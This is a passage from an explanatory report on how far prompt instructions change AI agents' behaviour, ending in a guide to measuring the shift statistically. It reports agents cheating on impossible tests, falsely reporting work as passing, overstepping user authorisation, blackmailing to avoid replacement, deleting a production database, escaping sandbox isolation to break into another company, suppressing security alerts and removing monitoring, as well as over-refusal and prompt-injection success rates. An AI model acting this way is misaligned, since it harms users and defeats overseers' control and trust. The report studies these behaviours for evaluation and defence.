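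All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Mu and colleagues found that the reasoning models of the time were better than ordinary chat models on only some tests. Models have since become far better at including long lists of required words, but those tests give them no reason to leave a word out. A closer comparison for 2026 is Yang and colleagues' study of contribution rules. Their agents, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly carried out the user's request to fix a bug even when the rules file quoted the project's ban on AI contributions. This shows that newer models still often follow an immediate request over a standing rule. It is not a direct test of the ranking, because the conflict was between a user and a third party's policy, and coding tools don't always put the rules file in the system prompt. Finding out whether newer models favour the immediate request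 less often than those of early 2025 would require testing both on the same conflicts.

### Two rules that clashed

A framework can also compete with itself. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file for finance and healthcare software, covering how to handle money, passwords and customer data. Four coding agents then did three tasks on each of a set of small web applications that Dhuri had built. Claude Code worked on 20 applications and the others on about 12 each. Dhuri ran each agent with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of nearly the same length, then checked the finished programs with tests that the agents could not read.

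With the rules file, three agents scored within 2.5 percentage points of their no-file results. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file and 100% with the neutral file, but only 67.7% with the rules file. Since it did well with the neutral file, the extra text alone probably didn't cause the drop.

The cause was a clash between instructions in the file, which Dhuri had not planned. One line required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. Another required an *idempotency key*, a unique code attached to a request, for any operation that a caller might repeat, such as a payment. If a program receives the same payment request twice, the key lets it recognise the repeat and charge the customer only once. A further line required the agent to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, but also not to invent scope.

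Codex CLI applied the rule about keys strictly and required a key even for operations where the task had not mentioned one. The hidden tests sent no key, so programs that worked as Codex CLI intended failed them but passed the agent's own tests. In 11 of its 36 tasks with the rules file, the agent reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Those 11 tasks come from only four applications, because a requirement added in the first task remained in place for the next two.

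It is debatable whether Codex CLI failed at all. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests according to one reading of the file and accepts that the agent's reading is defensible. A reviewer whose main worry was double charging might have written tests that send a key and check what happens without one, and the other three agents could then have had the worse scores. A miss rate for a framework with conflicting rules depends on which rule the tester puts first. (The four applications in which Codex CLI did worst handled access control, insurance-style claims and scheduling, so even a strict reviewer might have found the keys excessive there.)

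Each agent worked only once on each application with each file, apart from a few repeats by Claude Code. The 95% interval for Codex CLI's loss, 11 to 53 points, reflects differences between applications. It doesn't show how often the agent would interpret the file the same way in repeated runs.

The rules file also had almost no room to improve the results. With no file, the agents already passed 98.2% of the hidden tests on average. Dhuri's automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all the conditions, and every one was a false alarm. A rules file can't reduce a bug rate of zero, so the results aren't evidence that such files generally do more harm than good.

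Dhuri had also planned to compare how often agents crossed forbidden boundaries with and without the rules file. In these tests, a task might fail at the approved address when an old address, marked "do not use", would have worked. Dhuri meant to run both conditions with and without a filter, or "gate", that blocked forbidden requests, but a script error kept the gate on in every test that had one. Dhuri could therefore count attempts, which occurred in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, but could not see how agents in either condition behaved when nothing stopped them. Five attempts, all by the same agent, are too few to show whether the file made a difference.

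### Routines from earlier in the session

An agent's past actions remain in its context and can lead it to continue an approach that no longer works. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, examined this with a method from psychology, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, a person learns by trial and error to sort cards by one rule, and the experimenter then changes the rule without warning.

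In Ye's version, an agent arranges meetings over as many as 90 turns. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All the tools have neutral descriptions, but only one group works at any moment. Which group works changes after turn 15 and can change again after turns 40 and 65. The agent isn't told about these changes, and calling a tool that has stopped working just returns a failure with no explanation.

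The score multiplies the agent's success across the stretches that follow each possible change:

$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

Here *s*ₖ is the share of time-finding calls that go to the working group in stretch *k*. An agent that sends half its calls there in each of three stretches scores 0.5³, or about .13, and one that sends 95% scores about .86. Multiplying the shares therefore turns a moderate difference in each stretch into a large difference in the final score.

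Ye then added a short instruction to the agent's standing prompt. The agent was to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. There were 16 runs per model without the instruction and 8 with it, and each run branched into several sequences of changes. The last two columns show how often the agent never called the working group in a turn, in stretches where that group had not worked before:

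| Model | Score without instruction | Score with instruction | Turns without the working group, no instruction | Turns without the working group, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .14 | .86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .38 | .74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | .13 | .15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .25 | .32 | 61% | 52% |

The rise from .14 to .86 is less dramatic than it looks, because an agent can score low and still complete its task. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with the others, and it completed between 69% and 100% of turns, depending on the sequence of changes. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from dropping redundant calls. The instruction forbade mixing groups and the score penalises mixing, so Ye was partly measuring whether GPT-5.5 would follow the instruction.

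DeepSeek's improvement matters more for the work itself. Without the instruction, it tended to pick one group early and stay with it. In the final stretch of one sequence of changes, 9 of its 16 runs without the instruction sent at most a fifth of their calls to the working group, compared with none of the runs with it. In one run with the instruction, the agent tried all three groups in the turn after the change, found the one that worked and used only that group from then on.

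In MiMo's log from the same point in a run without the instruction, the agent's routine led it to a false conclusion. When the familiar tools failed, it went from three time-finding calls a turn to eight, but all eight used the two groups of tools it already knew. It then drafted an email telling the participants that no time was available, although a tool in the third group could have found them one.

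When Ye reran one sequence with clearer error messages, which described the tool as temporarily unavailable, the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek barely changed. There were only five reruns for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek, but they suggest that the agents needed an instruction to switch more than better information about the failure.

Accumulated examples partly explain this. Each past tool call is an example of an agent using that tool, and the whole history stayed in the context because no run was long enough to trigger compaction. But that history also included the failures. In one run, DeepSeek used the wrong group for 25 turns after a change, with new failures in the context each time. A model that weighed the results of its calls sensibly would have switched much sooner.

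Ye also found that the descriptions of the tools affected how widely the agents searched. In two further sets of tasks, the descriptions presented groups of tools either as complementary parts of one service or as rival providers of the same thing. The rival version led agents to use fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs. With five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from using all five to about one, usually the right one. Gemini went from 3.5 groups to 1.2 but settled on a group that didn't work, so its score stayed near zero.

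### Why a measured shift may not transfer

Ye's instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from .14 to .86, but MiMo's only from .13 to .15. Different baselines can't explain this gap, because the two models started with almost the same score on the same tasks. No change of scale can make the two gains equal either, so the instruction itself had a different effect on each model.

The models also behaved differently despite similar starting scores. GPT-5.5 scored low mainly because it called extra tools, while MiMo often left out the one that worked. An instruction can be enough for a model that has already found the right tool and only needs to stop calling the others. Ye points out that the two models that responded well also rank as more capable on a general index. Capability is a plausible explanation, but the four models come from four developers and differ in many other ways, so this sample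 can't show that capability made the difference.

An average over models does not transfer any better. Across Dhuri's four agents, the hidden-test score fell from 98.2% to 90.9% with the rules file. In matched comparisons, the drop was 7.7 points with Codex CLI included and 1.3 without it. The average would mislead both a team that uses Claude Code and one that uses Codex CLI. Even for Codex CLI, the file lowered the score on only half of the applications, so a test on the other six would have shown no drop.

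A new rule can also change what an old one achieves. Suppose the retailer, whose refund rule cut unauthorised promises from 40% to 8%, adds an instruction to settle every complaint in a single conversation. If this instruction raises the log-odds of a promise by 1.5, the rate with both rules is 28%. The refund rule still lowers the log-odds by about 2, since the rate without it would now be 75%. But more than three times as many customers receive a promise as before, and anyone relying on the earlier test will not know about the increase.

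Some findings carry over from one harness to another. Ye repeated the test in a second harness with four runs per model, and GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo each kept their characteristic pattern of tool use. In SkillsBench, however, changing the harness cut the rate at which Gemini opened skills by 36 points. A developer can't tell in advance whether a particular shift in behaviour will carry over, and has to measure it again when the model, the harness or the rest of the framework changes.

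A change of model is easy to overlook. Dhuri's plan specified a model for Codex CLI, but the command that started the agent didn't name one, so it ran on the product's default, gpt-6.1-sol. If a team leaves the same setting blank and the default changes, its rules file could have a different effect even though nobody has edited it.

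## How far prompts reduce harmful or dishonest conduct

Developers also write instructions to stop a model from lying, cheating or doing things its user never authorised. The retailer's refund rule is an example, because an unauthorised promise misleads a customer about money. Several research groups have tested the same model with and without such an instruction, or with weaker and stronger versions of it. The unwanted conduct almost disappeared in one case, barely changed in others, and seems to have become more common in another.

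### Promises that an assistant cannot keep

If a chatbot has no scheduling tool and answers "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am", no reminder will come, because the program doesn't run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an *empty commitment* as a promise of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or software can carry out. They also count two related failures, in which the assistant claims to have done something it never did ("Reminder set") or has a suitable tool but promises the action without calling it.

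Four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights each received 293 requests. Typical requests were to remind the user to pay the rent or to remember a shellfish allergy for next time. In the basic condition, the models had no tools and the prompt did not mention what happens after a reply. An automatic checker found a failure in 45.9% of the 1,172 replies (95% interval 41.7% to 50.1%).

The researchers then added a few factual sentences to the system prompt, beginning with "You run only when the user sends a message." These sentences gave no advice and prohibited nothing, but the failure rate fell by 20.9 percentage points (interval 17.8 to 23.9), to 25.0%. Most of the drop came from models admitting that they could not do what the user wanted. The drop varied a good deal between models. Ministral 3's failure rate fell from 60% to 25%, and Qwen3.5's only from 35% to 24%.

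The same sentences cut the failure rate of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 4.4% (13 of 293 replies) to 1.7% (5 replies). On the log-odds scale, this shift of −1.0 is almost equal to the smaller models' −0.9, although their failure rate fell by 20.9 percentage points. With so few GPT-6.1 Sol failures, the close match may be luck. The checker also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so the model judged its own replies.

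The factual sentences stopped helping once the smaller models had a scheduling tool. Without the sentences, these models failed in 14.8% of replies, and adding the sentences changed that rate by −0.1 percentage points (interval −2.0 to +2.0). A model told that it can schedule reminders may still promise one without scheduling it. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a "capability card", which named the right tool and told the model never to promise a later action that it had not scheduled. The card cut the failure rate by 40.6 points, to about 5%, when the models had no tools, but by only 4.4 points (interval 2.1 to 6.7) when they had a scheduler.

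The absolute rates are probably too high. Two people who labelled a sample of the replies agreed with only 69% of the checker's failure verdicts. The checker typically mistook an honest refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Removing all such cases would still leave a failure rate of at least 31.5% in the basic condition. Since honest refusals became more common after the researchers added the factual sentences, this mistake may make the improvement look smaller than it was. The rates also depend on the choice of requests, since about half came from templates, and these produced failures roughly twice as often as requests taken from real voice-assistant commands.

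The retailer could use the same method, with a sentence such as "you have no access to payments and cannot contact the accounts department". This would correct the assumption behind many kinds of promise, including the one its refund rule forbids. The experiment included no refund requests, so staff would have to test the sentence on their own conversations.

### A general request for honesty

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as stating something that contradicts what the speaker believes, with the intention that someone else will accept it. A false statement made out of ignorance is therefore not a lie. To test a model, they first ask it a factual question several times in a neutral way and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state the opposite, such as writing a company's press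 statement. If the statement contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie.

Across 1,500 situations, ten leading models of early 2025 lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to be somewhat less honest.

Ren and colleagues then put a general instruction before each situation's own system prompt, asking the model to respond in a way that is "honest and truthful". The share of situations without a lie rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. With 1,500 situations, gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining part of each model to make its internal activations more "honest" raised the share by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither approach was clearly better, and both models still lied in many situations.

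Some of these gains may reflect evasion rather than honesty, because a model that dodges the question scores the same as one that tells the truth. Both models also date from 2023, and instructions tend to have more effect on newer ones. The result is still a useful example of a broad principle competing with a specific request. The model can see from the situation exactly which false statement would help, and the instruction adds only a general reminder that honesty is desirable.

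### Cheating on impossible tasks

Coding agents often check their work by running tests, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. An agent can pass a test without solving the problem, for example by deleting the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat in this way by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written description of each task. For example, the description might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by departing from the description, so the pass rate on these tasks is the cheating rate.

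Some short, single-file coding problems were made impossible to solve honestly by altering their tests to contradict the description. On these, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest of four prompts and 1% with the strictest. The strictest prompt told the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if any of them contradicted the description, and not to adjust its code to fit them. The same change of prompt reduced o3's cheating rate from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to how well the models solved the original, solvable versions of the problems.

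The fall from 92% to 1% must have come from the further instructions in the stricter prompts, which said that tests can be wrong and gave the model something else to do when it found one that was. The prohibition on modifying the tests can't explain the fall, because all four prompts, including the loosest, ended with it in capitals. The loosest also told the model to pass all the tests, which no honest solution could do, but when Zhong and colleagues removed that demand, both models still cheated more than 85% of the time.

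The same kind of prompt change reduced cheating far less on larger tasks, in which the agent repairs a real software project with many files. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Over 79% of the cheating by Claude models on these tasks consisted mainly of editing the tests, the one thing the prompt explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which the ban didn't cover. For example, they wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counts as equal to anything.

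Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let the agent immediately end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. The prompt had already told the agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the software had kept returning failed attempts and asking for more. The new option therefore changed both the software and the instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

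Anthropic has tested newer models on impossible tasks with and without an instruction against cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems without the instruction and 20.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without it and 37.5% with it. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 problems per test. If there were 40, Opus 4.6 cheated on 18 without the instruction and 15 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

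### The same instruction on different tasks

Strengthening an agent's instructions also helps protect it against outsiders who try to use it maliciously. *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (Gibson, 2026) reports an experiment in which Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh rewrote the security prompts of coding agents. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, but attacks spread over several exchanges still succeeded 46.88% of the time, down from 75%. These percentages are consistent with 77 single-message attacks and 32 longer ones, both before and after the rewrite. If those are the real counts, the true fall for the longer attacks could be anywhere from about 5 to 51 percentage points.

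The table puts the comparisons on one scale. For ImpossibleBench, the two rates are for a looser and a stricter prompt, and both prompts forbid editing the tests. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Conduct and task | Model | Without the added text | With it | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty promises, no tools, facts added | Four small open models | 45.9% | 25.0% | −0.9 |
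| Empty promises, no tools, facts added | GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.4% | 1.7% | −1.0 |
| Empty promises, no tools, orders added | Four small open models | 45.9% | 5.3% | −2.7 |
| Empty promises, scheduler, facts added | Four small open models | 14.8% | 14.7% | 0.0 |
| Empty promises, scheduler, orders added | Four small open models | 14.8% | 10.4% | −0.4 |
| Cheating, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | −7.0 |
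| Cheating, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | −0.5 |
| Cheating, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | −0.2 |
| Cheating, Anthropic's coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | −0.9 |
| Cheating, Anthropic's coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | −0.3 |
| Attacks in one message | Coding agents | 19.5% | 2.6% | −2.2 |
| Attacks over several exchanges | Coding agents | 75% | 46.9% | −1.2 |

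GPT-5 accounts for the largest shift in the table and for one of the smallest, with similar instructions. Different baselines can't explain this. A push of −7.0 on the software projects would have taken cheating from 66% to about 0.2%, and the measured rate was 54%. (The −7.0 is itself imprecise, since a rate of 1% rests on very few cases of cheating.)

One plausible reason is that the strict prompt works only if the model notices that a test is wrong. In a short problem, the description and the faulty test are a few lines apart. In a project with many files, the agent first has to find the relevant behaviour, and it may treat the test as the more precise statement of what the user wants. The projects also ran in different software with more tools, so task length may not be the only cause. A developer who reads that a prompt cut cheating from 92% to 1% should not expect a similar drop from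 an agent working on a large codebase.

### Limits that the user sets

Users often imply limits on what an agent may do without stating them. In one task from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it posts sensitive code in a reply under the user's name without authorisation.

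Zhang and colleagues built 286 such tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. A person who labelled 100 of the runs agreed with the judge model on 97.

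The 19.2% overstepping rate that Zhang and colleagues report is best read as a rate for difficult tasks, because every task was based on a case that had already gone wrong and contains some pressure to overstep. The rate for everyday errands may be much lower, so their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them goes too far. The reported rate may also be too low for the tasks tested, because the judge looked only for oversteps that the researchers had listed in advance. The study does not measure how much an explicit prohibition would help, since the researchers compared models, harnesses and kinds of pressure rather than prompts with and without a prohibition.

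More reasoning made no difference overall; agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more oversteps than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%), so a prompt that prepares an agent only for attackers would miss the more common cause.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower for agents that asked (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.48 to 0.75). This suggests trying an instruction such as "ask me before you do anything I haven't mentioned", but it doesn't show that it would work. The agents chose when to ask, and an agent that asks may be more careful in general. The simulated user was also always available and refused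 every improper proposal, which real users might not do if they got tired of confirming things.

Explicitly prohibiting harmful conduct does not reliably prevent it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in a fictional company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Direct instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

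In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude reportedly deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, along with its backups. Gibson notes that the agent had explicit instructions against destructive actions. A single case like this is enough to show that such instructions don't guarantee safety, but not to estimate how often they fail, which could be one time in ten or one in a million. An estimate would also require the number of comparable sessions in which an agent had the same instructions and the chance to delete something, but didn't.

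### System prompts in finished products

Companies that sell a chat assistant usually add a long system prompt that includes safety instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai, the company's chat site, than with no system prompt, both in single replies and in longer conversations. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that their responses on child safety had some room for improvement. Updates to the site's system prompt largely fixed both problems.

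These findings support the use of such prompts, but they also mean that some of the safe behaviour comes from the product's system prompt rather than from the model. A retailer that pays to use the model does not get Anthropic's system prompt. If the retailer's own prompt has only a few lines about refunds and tone, a customer in distress may get a worse reply than they would on claude.ai.

OpenAI reports a much larger effect. During internal security tests in July 2026, its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test to measure the tendency to compromise infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.

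For rare conduct, a hundredfold drop is a push of about −4.6, larger than almost any in the table. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the prompt. OpenAI also gave no rates. A hundredfold drop from 50% leaves one run in 200, which would be alarming across thousands of runs, while the same drop from 1% leaves one in 10,000. The word "can" may also mean that a hundredfold drop is the best case.

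OpenAI's account of the causes resembles Zhong and colleagues' findings. The agents rarely gave up on their security puzzles, even when a puzzle seemed impossible. They had set up an unauthorised message board, and 93% of the puzzles they discussed there were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and to stop or ask for clarification. Recognising a limit did not always stop an agent from exceeding it. One agent paused after reasoning that its assignment did not cover Hugging Face, but carried on when another agent posted "GO".

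### Instructions that make things worse

An instruction against one kind of bad conduct can produce another. Tang and colleagues' capability card reduced empty promises, but when a scheduler was available, it also raised the share of requests that the models refused but could have served by 8.8 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 11.4). For example, the assistant refused to set reminders even though it had the tool to do so. The plain factual sentences raised such refusals by only 1.9 points, but they did not reduce empty promises. A team that measures only empty promises would choose the card and not notice that the assistant had become less useful.

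Forbidding a behaviour sometimes seems to increase it. Anthropic tested models on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. An instruction against cheating lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but *Reward Hacking* reports that Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. One speculative explanation is that mentioning cheating makes it more likely in a model that doesn't reliably act on the word "not". The rise could also be chance if the test had only a few dozen tasks. Either way, there is no sign that the instruction reduced cheating by Opus 4.6 on these tasks.

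Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, which Gibson also describes, began with harmless instructions. Someone had told a coding agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent later took this to cover automatic security alerts too, and told a second agent to suppress notifications to the security team, although the second agent had identified the action as unsafe. Three days later, another agent handed off a software migration with the instruction to preserve monitoring "as appropriate", and the receiving agent removed the monitoring. The ban on messages was too broad for its purpose, and "as appropriate" let the receiving agent decide whether to keep a safeguard.

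Stating the purpose of a rule may prevent some of these errors. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which the model found an indirect way round a ban on modifications, apparently to help the customer. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy to make clear that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. The retailer's rule has a similar gap. An assistant that may never promise a refund could still offer a "goodwill payment" of the same amount, unless the rule explains that only staff may commit the retailer's money.

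## How to measure the shift against a baseline

A rule can nearly eliminate a behaviour on one task and barely change it on another, so a developer has to test it on the tasks it is meant for. Suppose the retailer's assistant sometimes invents delivery dates. Staff write a rule that it may give a date only if the order record contains one, and they want to know how much the rule helps.

### Running the comparison

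Before running anything, the staff write down which conversations to count and what counts as a failure. Here they count only conversations in which a customer asks when an order will arrive and the record contains no date. They also decide whether a reply such as "it usually takes three days" is an invented date. If they leave such questions until they have read the replies, they may unintentionally settle doubtful cases in the rule's favour.

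The definitions also have to work for every system in the test. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) at first sorted coding tasks by effort using the number of turns the agent took. Codex logs a whole session as one turn, so this method wrongly discarded eight demanding tasks. Khatri recovered them by counting tool calls instead.

The staff then fix and record the model version and all the settings. McMillan used a separate installation of Claude Code that could not update itself during the study, reset the codebase to the same state before each session, and logged the exact model and a digital fingerprint of each rules file. The temperature should be the one customers will get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this can change the model's average score as well as its consistency. It can also increase the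 variance between questions. In an example with true/false questions whose success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, lowering the temperature to 0 triples this variance.

The same customer messages then go to the assistant without the rule, with the rule, and with a neutral control in its place, a passage of similar length and format on an irrelevant subject, such as the history of the shop. Everything else in the system prompt stays the same. Comparing the rule with no rule gives its total effect, while comparing it with the neutral passage isolates the effect of its content. The control matters because Murray and colleagues found that sample exchanges on unrelated subjects can weaken a trained habit. But no passage is perfectly neutral. A shop history that praises honest service might make the assistant more careful about dates, so two very different passages are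 safer than one. Kim and colleagues used "neutral" differently, to mean a plain request to do the task without emphasis. Such a prompt is a good baseline for testing emphasis, but it does not show what adding irrelevant text would do.

Researchers should run each message several times in each condition, because a single reply may not be typical. Alternating the conditions also helps, because a change on the provider's servers then affects all three alike.

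Finally, someone scores the replies without knowing which condition produced them. The staff shuffle the replies and remove the labels, and if the judge is a model, they leave the system prompt out of its input. Some replies still reveal their condition, such as one that says "I can only give dates from your order record."

### Four measures of one result

Say the staff use 200 messages and score one reply to each. The assistant invents a date in 20 conversations without the rule and in 6 with it. Let *p*₀ be the failure rate without the rule (10%) and *p*₁ the rate with it (3%). Four measures are in common use:

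$$\text{risk difference}=p_0-p_1\qquad\qquad \text{risk ratio}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}\qquad\qquad h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}$$

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 7 points | 2.2 to 11.8 points | How many failures does the rule prevent per 100 conversations? |
| Risk ratio | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.73 | What share of the failures remains? |
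| Odds ratio | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.71 | How hard did the rule push, whatever the baseline? |
| Cohen's *h* | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.49 | How easy is the change to detect? |

The risk difference, which is the shift in percentage points, is usually the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to adopt the rule. A fall from 10% to 3% is seven points, or about one fewer invented date in every 14 conversations. The same result sounds more impressive as a risk ratio, because the rule removes 70% of the failures, but the ratio would be the same if failures fell from 10 in a million to 3 in a million.

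The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is the push in log-odds, here −1.3. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal for rare failures but diverge for common ones. If a rule cuts a failure rate from 90% to 60%, the risk ratio is 0.67 and the odds ratio is 0.17. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the risk ratio will think the rule removed five sixths of the failures, when it removed a third.

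Cohen's *h* stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where counts vary less by chance, so detecting a given *h* takes about the same number of conversations at any baseline. About 180 conversations per condition give an 80% chance of detecting an *h* of 0.30. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which would make the delivery rule's effect fairly small. The effect may still matter to the retailer, because the rule removes most of the invented dates.

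Both ratios are undefined when the baseline is zero, as it was for McMillan's marker, because they require dividing by zero. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a case to every count, but the adjusted ratio then depends mostly on the size of the baseline sample. Suppose a required phrase appears in none of 200 replies without a rule and in 140 of 200 with it. The adjusted odds ratio is about 930. If the phrase were absent from all of 2,000 baseline replies instead, the ratio would be about 9,300, although the rule had the same effect. The risk difference is 70 percentage points in both cases, and *h* also remains usable. If the baseline is a *failure* rate of zero, as it was for bugs in Dhuri's test, no measure will show an improvement.

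### Error bars and small samples

The interval for the risk difference comes from its standard error, which estimates how much the result would vary if the staff repeated the whole test with new conversations:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

With 200 conversations in each condition, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 4.8, so the interval runs from 2.2 to 11.8 points. If the staff repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. The rule very probably helps, but the data are consistent with anything from one prevented failure in 45 conversations to one in 8 or 9.

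The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that it works with thousands of questions but argue against it for fewer than a few hundred. They simulated tests for which they knew the true success rate, then checked how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The formula fails completely when every answer has the same result. A model that passes 20 tests out of 20 gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that it is certain to pass every time.

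For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which never has zero width, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For the 6 failures in 200, the usual formula gives 0.6% to 5.4% and the Wilson interval gives 1.4% to 6.4%. For the difference between two rates, they prefer the Bayesian method, which gives roughly 2 to 12 percentage points for the delivery rule. The choice of method hardly affects the conclusion at this sample size, but with 20 conversations in each condition it could determine whether the rule seemed to work.

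### Pairing

The staff used the same 200 messages in every condition, and the formula above ignores this. Some messages are difficult with or without the rule, for example those from customers who demand an exact day. Comparing the two replies to each message removes much of this variation. Let *v*₀ and *v*₁ be the variances of the scores without and with the rule on the same *n* messages, and *c* their covariance. The variance of the average difference is then

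$$\frac{v_0+v_1-2c}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the same questions tend to be difficult in both conditions, and more overlap makes the variance of the difference smaller. Miller developed this calculation mainly for comparing two models, but it also works for two prompts.

Suppose 4 messages led to an invented date in both conditions, 16 only without the rule and 2 only with it. The totals are still 20 and 6, but pairing narrows the interval from 7 ± 4.8 points to 7 ± 4.0. Without pairing, the staff would need about 280 conversations per condition for the same precision. They also learn that the rule apparently introduced failures on two messages, which the totals don't show. With only one reply to each message in each condition, those two failures could be due to chance. Repeated runs would show whether the rule causes them.

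### Clustering

Replies from one session tend to resemble one another, because each becomes part of the context for the next. If the staff score several replies per session, they have less information than the number of replies suggests. The *design effect* gives the size of the loss. With *m* outputs in each session and a correlation *r* between outputs of the same session, it is

$$1+(m-1)r$$

Suppose the 200 replies in each condition came from 20 sessions of ten replies, with a correlation of 0.3 between replies in the same session. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so each condition has the equivalent of 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent replies. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, about 1.9, which widens the unpaired interval for the delivery rule to between −2.2 and 16.2 points. This interval includes zero, so the same counts of 20 and 6 are now compatible with the rule having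 no effect.

These values are realistic. One test in Miller's article, MGSM, contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. When Miller accounted for the relation between translations of the same problem, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, it rose by a factor of 3.05. McMillan's 16,050 functions came from 1,650 sessions, also about ten per session, so they provide much less information than 16,050 independent trials would.

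The design effect assumes sessions of equal size and a single correlation. Miller instead works directly from the scores, with a formula equivalent to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{j}D_j^2}$$

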